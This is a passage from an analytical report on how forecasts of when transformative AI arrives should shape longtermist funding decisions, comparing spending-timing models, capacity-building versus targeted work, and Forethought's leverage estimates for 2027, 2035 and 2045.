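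If the singularity's arrival preserves influence only half the time and erases it otherwise, all the shares halve, but the comparison between fast and slow doesn't change. Influence on the far future does become less valuable relative to ordinary benefits, so a donor who doubts that lock-in will happen has less reason to give up certain gains today for it.

### Four uses of money and effort

The next table shows how much stronger the influence of each kind of work must be to match work that takes effect immediately. The delay for each kind is invented, and the fade rate is still 2%.

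| Work | Delay in years | Share kept, early | Share kept, late | Strength needed, early | Strength needed, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work on the transition | 0 | 69% | 44% | 1 | 1 |
| A new law or treaty | 5 | 45% | 44% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| A campaign to change public values | 15 | 21% | 37% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Health and schooling for children | 40 | 5% | 12% | 15 | 3.7 |

If the singularity arrives soon, economic development loses the most value as a way to influence the far future, because it affects the transition largely through people who are now children. Its direct benefits may still justify it, but its flow-through effects would add little.

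Ord (2024) explains in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that speeding up development everywhere could even be harmful. If all progress came a year earlier but humanity still ended on the same date, people would lose a year at today's standard of living and gain one at the higher standard they reach by the end. If the end also came a year earlier, they would lose that year and gain nothing. Faster growth would pay for more computing power as well as better hospitals, so it could also bring a dangerous transition forward. Karnofsky's view that faster is safer therefore holds only if protection against the dangers improves faster than the dangers grow.

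Moral advocacy has a clearer connection to lock-in. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* describes the hope that it will have a lasting influence on society "or its successor". If AI systems preserve whatever people value when the singularity arrives, persuading people to care about animals beforehand could matter for an extremely long time. But if the systems work out what people would value after much more thought, a campaign gains little by only bringing forward a conclusion people would have reached anyway. If a small group controls the transition, changing that group's views matters more than changing the public's.

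In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) says that changing long-run social values seems far-fetched, but his main objection is that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it worked. One problem is that people with opposite values can all make the same argument for promoting their own. If each group campaigns to lock in its values before the deadline, much of their effort cancels out, and they may find it harder to agree on anything.

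Institutions are less exposed to this difficulty because people who disagree about values can still agree on rules for living together. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that the usual case for giving priority to the far future is more robust for institutions than for individual actions. The value of institutional work depends heavily on how long it takes. On the early distribution, a law that takes five years is worth a third less than immediate action. On the late distribution it loses almost nothing, because its later start makes up for the small chance of missing the transition. A new international organisation that needs 15 years to gain authority belongs in the row for moral advocacy.

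Direct work on the transition includes research on controlling AI systems, which comes out ahead in the table under both distributions, and decisions about who will hold power. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests in *How to Make the Future Better* that no single country should be allowed to dominate the world after AGI, perhaps by building it through a multilateral project. He argues that even a democracy could become autocratic once its economy and army no longer depend on people's labour. He also wants rules for space, because a country or company with a temporary technical lead could claim enough unowned resources there to make its lead permanent. Such plans carry risks, including an arms race.

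*Better Futures* separates the chance of surviving this century from the value of the future if we do survive. The expected value of the future is the product of the two, so preventing extinction is only part of direct work. Suppose the chance of survival is 90% and the future after survival is worth 20% of the best possible one. The expected value is then 18% of the best possible. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 20%, while improving the future after survival from 20% to 30% would raise it to 27%.

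Wiblin (2016), in *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects*, favoured combining targeted work on existential risk with the promotion of peace and wisdom. That mix suits someone unsure of the date, since peace between the leading powers would help during a transition in 3 years or in 30. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, ask whether only a few kinds of action can predictably improve the far future or whether many can, and don't settle the question. An early singularity favours the view that only a few can, because many of the others would need decades to work.

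### Whether the present is unusually influential

In a 2019 essay, MacAskill doubted that we live at the most influential time in history, meaning the time when someone with a given amount of resources can do the most for the long-run future. He argued that this claim should start with a very low probability. If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries and we have no other information, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise that chance to only about 1%.

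He also argued that influence has tended to grow as people have learned more. Someone in 1600 who tried to shape the distant future might well have spent everything on spreading the form of Christianity they believed was correct. We are probably making mistakes as large, and our successors will recognize some of them.

Ord replied that the starting probability shouldn't be the same for every century. Early generations can affect everyone who comes later, and the first chance to cause extinction or a permanent lock-in comes when the technology first appears. Karnofsky gives a different reason to think the present is unusual. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about $10^{70}$ times as large, which is more than one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at this pace can therefore last for only a small part of a long history.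 This weakens the objection that any claim to live in a special time must be wrong, although fast growth alone doesn't give anyone influence over what follows.

The arrival date affects both of MacAskill's arguments. Leaving decisions to wiser successors works only if those successors get to make them. Under the early distribution, the singularity has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, when most decision-makers will be the same people as today. Under the late distribution the chance is 20%, and his case for patience is much stronger. To prefer fast action, a donor need only believe that acting now has more effect than acting later, not that this is the most influential century of all.

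MacAskill's doubts were about timing. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), he and Hilary Greaves still defended the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. His more recent proposals for the transition to AGI are also meant to be carried out before it arrives.

### When nobody knows the direction

The calculations so far have assumed that influence is good. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, warns that it is very hard to tell even whether the effects of our actions are positive or negative. A participant in the 2013 call mentioned researchers who believe that saving children from malaria lowers birth rates so much that the population ends up smaller. Karnofsky said that GiveWell had looked at studies of this question without reaching a conclusion. Even if the question were settled, a donor would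 still have to know whether a smaller population made the transition go better.

We can safely ignore some unknown effects. Helping a stranger across the road changes when she gets home, and so perhaps which children she has, but we have no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future peacemaker. Greaves distinguishes such cases from those where there are serious arguments on each side and no obvious way to balance them. Economic growth is one of the latter because it funds both safety research and the race to build AI, and we can't assume that the arguments cancel out just because nobody knows which is stronger.

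If an action is equally powerful whether it helps or harms, and it helps with probability $q$, its expected value is $2q-1$ times its strength. At 55%, the expected value is a tenth of the strength. On the early distribution, fast influence with a 55% chance of being good is worth about 7% of its initial strength, while slow influence with an 80% chance is worth about 13%. Greater confidence that the influence is good can therefore outweigh a threefold advantage in speed.

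Lock-in makes errors more harmful. The harm from an error fades as its influence fades, but an AI-run institution could preserve a mistake for as long as the institution lasts. This favours actions that let people correct mistakes later, such as a rule that any global settlement must be reviewed. People can support such a rule without knowing which values are best, but they have to believe that the reviewers will judge better than they can.

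## Deciding when to spend and which arrival dates to plan for

So far, this report has compared ways to use money or effort today. A funder can also invest the money and have more to spend in five or ten years. That makes sense only if the money can still do some good then, so the decision depends on the arrival date.

Suppose that invested money grows by 5% a year after inflation and is useless once the singularity arrives. After $t$ years, each dollar has an expected value of

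$$1.05^t\,S(t)$$

where $S(t)$ is the survival probability. Over five years, a dollar grows to \$1.28. The early distribution gives a 70% chance that the singularity has not arrived by then, so waiting multiplies the dollar's expected value by 0.89. The late distribution gives a 95% chance, so waiting multiplies it by 1.21. A funder who trusts the early distribution should spend now, and one who trusts the late distribution should wait.

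Waiting and spending now are equally good if the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years is about 22%. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* puts that chance at about one in five, so on his forecast the choice hardly matters. Waiting another year is better as long as the money's growth rate exceeds the hazard rate, which is the chance that transformative AI arrives that year if it hasn't already. A forecast with a distant median can therefore favour spending now if it puts a lot of probability on the next few years.

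Under this rule, the funder spends either everything now or nothing, because the rule assumes that every dollar does as much good as the last. Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that spending four times as much at one time does only twice as much good. The arrival date then matters much less. The funder should spend 62% of the money now under the early distribution and 46% now under the late one, with the rest spent in five years.

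Money might also keep some of its value after arrival. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Caleb Maresca suggested that AI could put billions of people out of work while raising the returns on capital, so a donor who had saved could help more of them. Tristan Cook expected money to be useless, because he thought that people would most likely lose control or die out and that even a good outcome would look very different from business as usual. On the early distribution, money would have to keep 28% of its value after arrival for a five-year wait to break even. A donor who wants to help the poor might reasonably hope for that, but one who funds AI safety research could not, because the research has to be done before the systems it is meant to make safe are built.

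### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens built a model to check whether early arrival dates justify faster spending, since people are bad at reasoning about exponential growth. In his model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, all AI safety donors share one fund and decide once a decade how much of it to spend on research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If AGI arrives before they have funded enough research, everyone dies; otherwise, they can spend the remaining money on whatever good things are then possible.

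In simplified form, the donors choose their spending to maximize

$$\sum_t P(\text{AGI arrives in decade } t)\;P(\text{research needed} \le R_t)\;\ln M_t$$

where $R_t$ is the research they have paid for by decade $t$ and $M_t$ is the money they have left. The logarithm means that doubling the leftover money always adds the same amount of value. Both uncertain quantities follow log-normal distributions, in which an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

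| Median date for AGI | Recommended spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% of the fund a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | rising to a peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years away | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Earlier dates call for faster spending, but the rates are low. A fund that earns 5% a year and spends 5% a year doesn't shrink. Spending falls after the median date because, under a log-normal distribution, the longer donors have waited for AGI, the longer they should expect to keep waiting.

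The low rates depend on the value Dickens gives to leftover money. An earlier version of the model only minimized the chance of extinction, and the best plan under it was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes the whole fund. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and on any scale. This makes waiting look safer than it is, because a funder who waited until AGI was close would find few trained people to hire. Dickens did not think the model was correct, but he took it as evidence that the intuition in favour of faster spending isn't just a mistake about compound growth.

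### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, gave leftover money no value and maximized only the probability that AGI goes well. Their funder divides spending between safety research and influence over the organisations that develop AGI. If we leave out influence, the model reduces to

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = x^{\eta}$$

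where $M$ is the fund, $r$ is its growth rate, $x$ is yearly spending and $R$ is the stock of research. The exponent $\eta$ is below 1, so returns diminish. Cook's guess was 0.3, which means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research in that year. This is a strong reason to spread spending over many years.

If AGI arrives when the stock of research is $R$, the probability of success is

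$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(R-R_0)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. $R_0$ is the amount of research that gives even odds, and $l$ sets how steep the curve is around that point. The best spending schedule gives the highest average probability of success over all the possible arrival dates. The full model has about 40 inputs, including a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The table shows the average share of the fund that the model recommended spending each year from 2022 to 2030. (Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for two of the hard cases.)

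| Making AGI safe is | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close and more slowly if it is far off. This is probably because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as research accumulates. When the problem is hard, a little research barely changes the odds, so the funder needs a lot of it to reach the steep part of the curve. With eight years to go, the funder can only get there by spending fast, but with more time it is better to let the fund grow first.

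Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that this was too little in almost every case. The best spending schedule improved the discounted probability of success by 2% to 39% compared with spending a constant 4% a year. In their standard case, making the fund ten times as large only about doubled that probability, from 32% to 67%.

The recommended rates look less drastic next to the growth Cook assumed, which started at 20% a year and fell towards 8.5%. A fund that grows by 20% and spends 12% still gets bigger. When he assumed slower growth, the model's recommended rates were lower but still exceeded both actual spending and the fund's growth.

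The assumption about growth soon looked optimistic. Cook had counted about \$32 billion of wealth among effective altruists, of which \$17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. A funder can lose its money long before any singularity, and should add that risk to the hazard rate when deciding whether to wait. Cook acknowledged that his inputs were rough, saying he had thought about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer.

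The model also shows the value of a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is a known number of months away. If the funder can spend 10% of the fund in the last six months before AGI, the success measure rises by 36%. If the alarm comes a year ahead and the funder can spend 20%, the measure rises by 56%. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic may be the closest thing to such an alarm so far, and a funder who treats it as one should already be spending the reserve.

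Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it mostly leaves out research done by other people. If others do a great deal of research, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. In the model, one funder also controls all the money, whereas several independent funders could each hold back in the hope that another will pay.

In an alternative version, a community divides its effort between building capacity and using that capacity up in direct work. The best time for maximum effort then comes after the most likely year of arrival. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this counterintuitive result discredits the model, but it can make sense when most of the probability falls after the most likely year. According to *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution for AI that matches top experts peaked in 2028 but gave only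 a 27% chance of arrival by 2028. A fast-growing community with that forecast could sensibly save some effort for the 73% chance that such AI has not arrived by then.

### Building capacity and doing targeted work

People can't save an hour of work for later, but they can spend it recruiting or training others. Ord used this point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) to argue that different kinds of work are best done at different times.

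The main reason to leave targeted research until late is what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, that AI developers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it plausible that targeted research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

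This problem affects capacity less, because money, advocates and political influence are useful whatever the danger turns out to be. Capacity can also grow, and Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could easily produce a hundred hours of later work. Changing a movement's direction is also worth more the earlier it happens, because a movement heading the wrong way wastes effort every year. He therefore recommended a decade of building capacity and choosing priorities, followed by more research on specific risks.

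He allowed for exceptions. Some research has to happen in stages, so adding people can't make up for a late start. Early research can also show whether a risk is real, or give the field enough academic standing to attract others.

Ord wrote this when surveys put the median date for human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. At 20% growth a year, one hour of recruitment becomes 1.7 hours of work after 3 years, 6.2 after 10 and 237 after 30, though Ord expected growth to level off before then. If arrival is three years away, growth adds so little that most effort should go straight into targeted work. Much of the work Ord assigned to later decades is already due under the early distribution.

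Dickens modelled the same question. He assumed that the community had 1% of the labour it would probably need, capacity-building returned 20% a year, and the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to do nothing but capacity-building until 2050, then spend about 30% of each decade's labour on research. This plan leaves an even chance that AGI arrives before the research starts, but it still came out best because 1% of the necessary labour would almost certainly fail anyway. Dickens was not sure that he had modelled labour correctly.

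Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for preparing for AI to arrive early even if that is unlikely. Many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon. If each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, an extra hour is worth half as much when everyone else will put in twice as many hours.

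Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. To compare the value of an extra hour of work on the early problem with its value on the later one, he multiplied three ratios, which he took from estimates by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the probability of early arrival relative to late, 1.5 for how much better people understood what would help with the early problem, and 10 for how much more work the later problem would eventually receive. The product is 3.3, so an extra hour was worth about three times as much on the early problem, even though early arrival was judged less than a quarter as likely.

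Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem attracts more work in proportion to the amount already done. The comparison then depends on past effort, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. This changes the answer to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later problem. He expected the truth to lie between the two assumptions. He recommended separate efforts for early and late arrival rather than one strategy for both, and thought that an unusually good opportunity on either side would often beat a typical one on the other.

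The estimates varied so much that swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the conclusion, and the probabilities have changed even more since then. The ratio was 0.22, but it is now 2.4 on the early distribution and 0.5 on the late one. With the other medians unchanged, both of Cotton-Barratt's models now favour work on early arrival even on the late distribution, by 7.5 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The factor of 10 is probably too high now, because many more people work on early arrival than in 2015. But on the late distribution, the direct-work model still favours the early problem as long as the later one will receive at least a third more effort than the early one.

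### Weighting the dates

Cotton-Barratt's calculation is an example of a general rule. A date's weight in planning should be its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if that date is the true one. The table applies this rule to the two distributions, using invented values for leverage. These values are highest for arrival in ten years, because that leaves enough time to get things done but not enough for others to do them first.

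| Years to arrival | Leverage | Early: probability | Early: planning weight | Late: probability | Late: planning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 2 | 30% | 44% | 15% | 26% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 25% | 28% | 40% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 15% | 6% | 40% | 17% |

Each arrival date's weight is its probability times its leverage, divided by the sum of these products for all the dates. For the early distribution, the products are 0.30, 0.60, 0.375 and 0.075, which add up to 1.35. Arrival in three years and arrival in ten are equally likely, but the ten-year date should get twice the weight.

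One project can help on several dates, so the planning weights are not shares of a budget. A project that takes five years and has lasting benefits helps on every date except the first. Under the early distribution, that first date has 30% of the probability but only 22% of the planning weight. Leverage also changes as people respond to it. If all funders switched to planning for the ten-year date, they would use up the best opportunities for it, and its leverage would fall.

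People who want to concentrate on very early arrival usually argue that there is little time, that few others are preparing, and that an AI takeover is more likely if AI advances fast. These all raise the leverage of the three-year date. Under the early distribution, that date would deserve more than half the weight only if its leverage were above 3.5 and the leverage of the other dates stayed the same.

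Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this, but he worries that people already working on the AI transition may have gone past hedging and be betting on early arrival. He once decided against writing another book because there might not be time. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. On his forecast, there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. On the early distribution it would keep 70%.

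Planning only for the most likely period neglects much of the distribution. In March 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A plan made only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the probability.

According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), another mistake is to choose the plan that minimizes regret instead of the one with the most impact. Suppose project A does 6 units of good whenever the singularity arrives, while project B does nothing if it arrives in three years and 10 units otherwise. B could do 6 units less good than A, while A could do only 4 less than B, so someone minimizing the worst regret picks A. But B has the higher expected value on both distributions, with 7 units on the early one and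 9.5 on the late one.

### Forethought's reply

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough note from January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, questions whether early dates offer more leverage. It considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Like *Better Futures*, it multiplies the chance of avoiding disaster, here an AI takeover, by the value of the future that follows.

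Reducing the risk of AI takeover is therefore worth more if the future it protects is good, and improving that future, for example by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, is worth more if a takeover is unlikely. The case for planning for early arrival dates usually considers only how much people can reduce the risk, not how good the future would be if they succeeded.

Two Forethought researchers estimated this value for each date by splitting it into conditions that a near-best future would have to meet. The first four rows show one researcher's estimates. Each row's probability assumes that there is no takeover and that the conditions above it have been met.

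| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| **All four** | **21%** | **27%** | **16%** |
| All four, other researcher | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

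Forethought gives 14% for the first researcher's 2045 total, but the four estimates multiply to 16%. The two researchers' estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of four or five, but both are highest for arrival in 2035, at roughly 30% to 50% above 2027. They rate 2027 lower mainly because a sudden transition makes a seizure of power more likely, and 2045 lower because they expect China or another authoritarian government to control more of the future by then.

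So someone working to prevent a takeover should concentrate on a 2027 arrival only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30% to 50% more than they could for a 2035 arrival. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well can probably do that. Funders probably can't, because new projects would have too little time to use tens of billions of dollars. Organisations can grow if they have more time, and if the transition is also slower, funders might be able to pay for AI systems that do safety research at a human level. Adding more of these systems would be far easier than hiring more people.

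For work that improves the future, Forethought tentatively favours planning for arrival in 2045, because it expects takeover to be less likely with more time to prepare. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% if arrival is early and 90% if it is late. A project that would improve the future by ten percentage points if there is no takeover then adds 6 points in the early case and 9 in the late one. Forethought could not tell whether such improvements get easier or harder with time. People will understand the problems better by 2045, but people worried about AI safety currently have unusually close links with the leading AI companies and may lose them.

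These results are fragile. Forethought admits that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 above 2035. The exercise is mainly useful for showing that leverage depends on both terms of the product.

Forethought also deliberately left out how likely each date is. Since January, Lifland and colleagues' forecasts have changed by more than the difference between any two of Forethought's leverage estimates. If the chance of arrival is 50% around 2027 and 15% around 2035, the later date needs more than 3.3 times the leverage to deserve equal weight. Leverage differences of 30% to 50% are too small to offset that gap. But leverage for 2027 has also fallen since January, because a year-long project is now less likely to finish in time.

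### Choices that barely depend on the date

The date matters most for work that is suited to one kind of future. Forethought gives several examples.

| Strategy | Worth most if arrival is |
|---|---|
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | early |
| Shares in today's leading AI companies | early |
| Outreach to school and university students | late |
| Support for candidates for junior political office | late |
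| Building up AI safety research in China | late |

The shares would gain most if the singularity arrives early, when a funder would have the least time to spend the proceeds, and they could crash if progress stalls. A funder who holds them and expects an early singularity has to sell in time for the money to be useful.

Many choices are less sensitive to the forecast. If leverage is equal, a project that takes five years to work has to promise 1.43 times as much good as one that works at once to be the better choice on the early distribution, and 1.05 times as much on the late one. The forecast changes the decision only if the slow project is between 5% and 43% better, and people often have one option that suits them much better than the rest. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it would remain the best about half the time after allowing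 for AI arrival dates. Longer delays widen the range in which the forecast matters, to between 1.25 and 2.5 times as good for a project that takes 15 years.

Work aimed at one arrival date can also help if the singularity comes at another. Researchers who prepare for arrival in 2027 will still benefit from their experience and colleagues if it comes in 2035. Ord suggests that people who are unsure of the date avoid plans that depend on who currently runs the AI companies and governments, and avoid claims that would discredit the whole field if 2030 passed uneventfully.

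For these reasons, some people consider research on arrival dates overrated. Requiring companies to test dangerous systems is worthwhile whether the singularity comes in 3 years or 30, and so is a cheap project with large benefits.

The argument is weaker for very expensive projects, such as buying a large stake in an AI company to influence it. Suppose a project costs \$1 billion and does \$2.5 billion worth of good, but only if the singularity arrives within ten years. Its expected benefit is \$1.5 billion under the early distribution, which justifies the cost, but only \$0.5 billion under the late one, which does not. If the same project cost \$10 million, it would be worth funding under either distribution.

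### Whether more forecasting is worth its cost

A better forecast has practical value only if it might change a decision. A funder can estimate that value in four steps.

1. List the available choices and find the best one on the current forecast.
2. Work out how far the forecast would have to move for another choice to become the best.
3. Estimate the chance that new research would move it that far, and how much better the new choice would then be.
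4. Multiply the two, and compare the result with the cost of the research, including any delay.

A funder with \$10 million might give the early and late distributions equal weight and have to choose between spending now and waiting five years. Waiting multiplies the money's expected value by 0.89 on the early distribution and 1.21 on the late one, which averages 1.05, so the funder should wait. Spending now becomes better only if the early distribution's weight rises above two thirds.

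Suppose a study is equally likely to move that weight up to 60% or down to 40%. The funder would wait in either case, so the study is worth nothing to this decision. Now suppose another study is equally likely to move the weight to 80% or 20%. At 80%, waiting would multiply the expected value by 0.96, so the funder does 4.3% better by spending at once. That result has a 50% chance, so the study is worth about 2.1% of the fund, or \$210,000. Even a study that established with certainty which distribution was right would be worth only about \$530,000.

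Delay can use up much of this value. If the best choice on the current forecast is to wait, the funder loses nothing by waiting for the study. If the best choice is to spend now, the funder loses about two percentage points for every year of study on the early distribution, because the hazard over the next five years averages about 7% a year and the money grows by 5%. The funder will also learn something without paying for a study, since METR and the AI companies will publish new measurements and it will become clear whether an automated researcher arrives in 2027. A study that reports after that is useful only if it adds to this public evidence.

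A published forecast can help many people at once. If funders with \$1 billion between them faced the same choice with the same beliefs, the study that was worth \$210,000 to one of them would be worth \$21 million to them all, though each might still refuse to pay for it alone. For a funder who is already confident, a study is worth paying for only if it has a realistic chance of showing that they are wrong by enough to reverse their decision. Someone who gives the early distribution 90% of the weight would have to lower that to below two thirds before waiting became the better choice.
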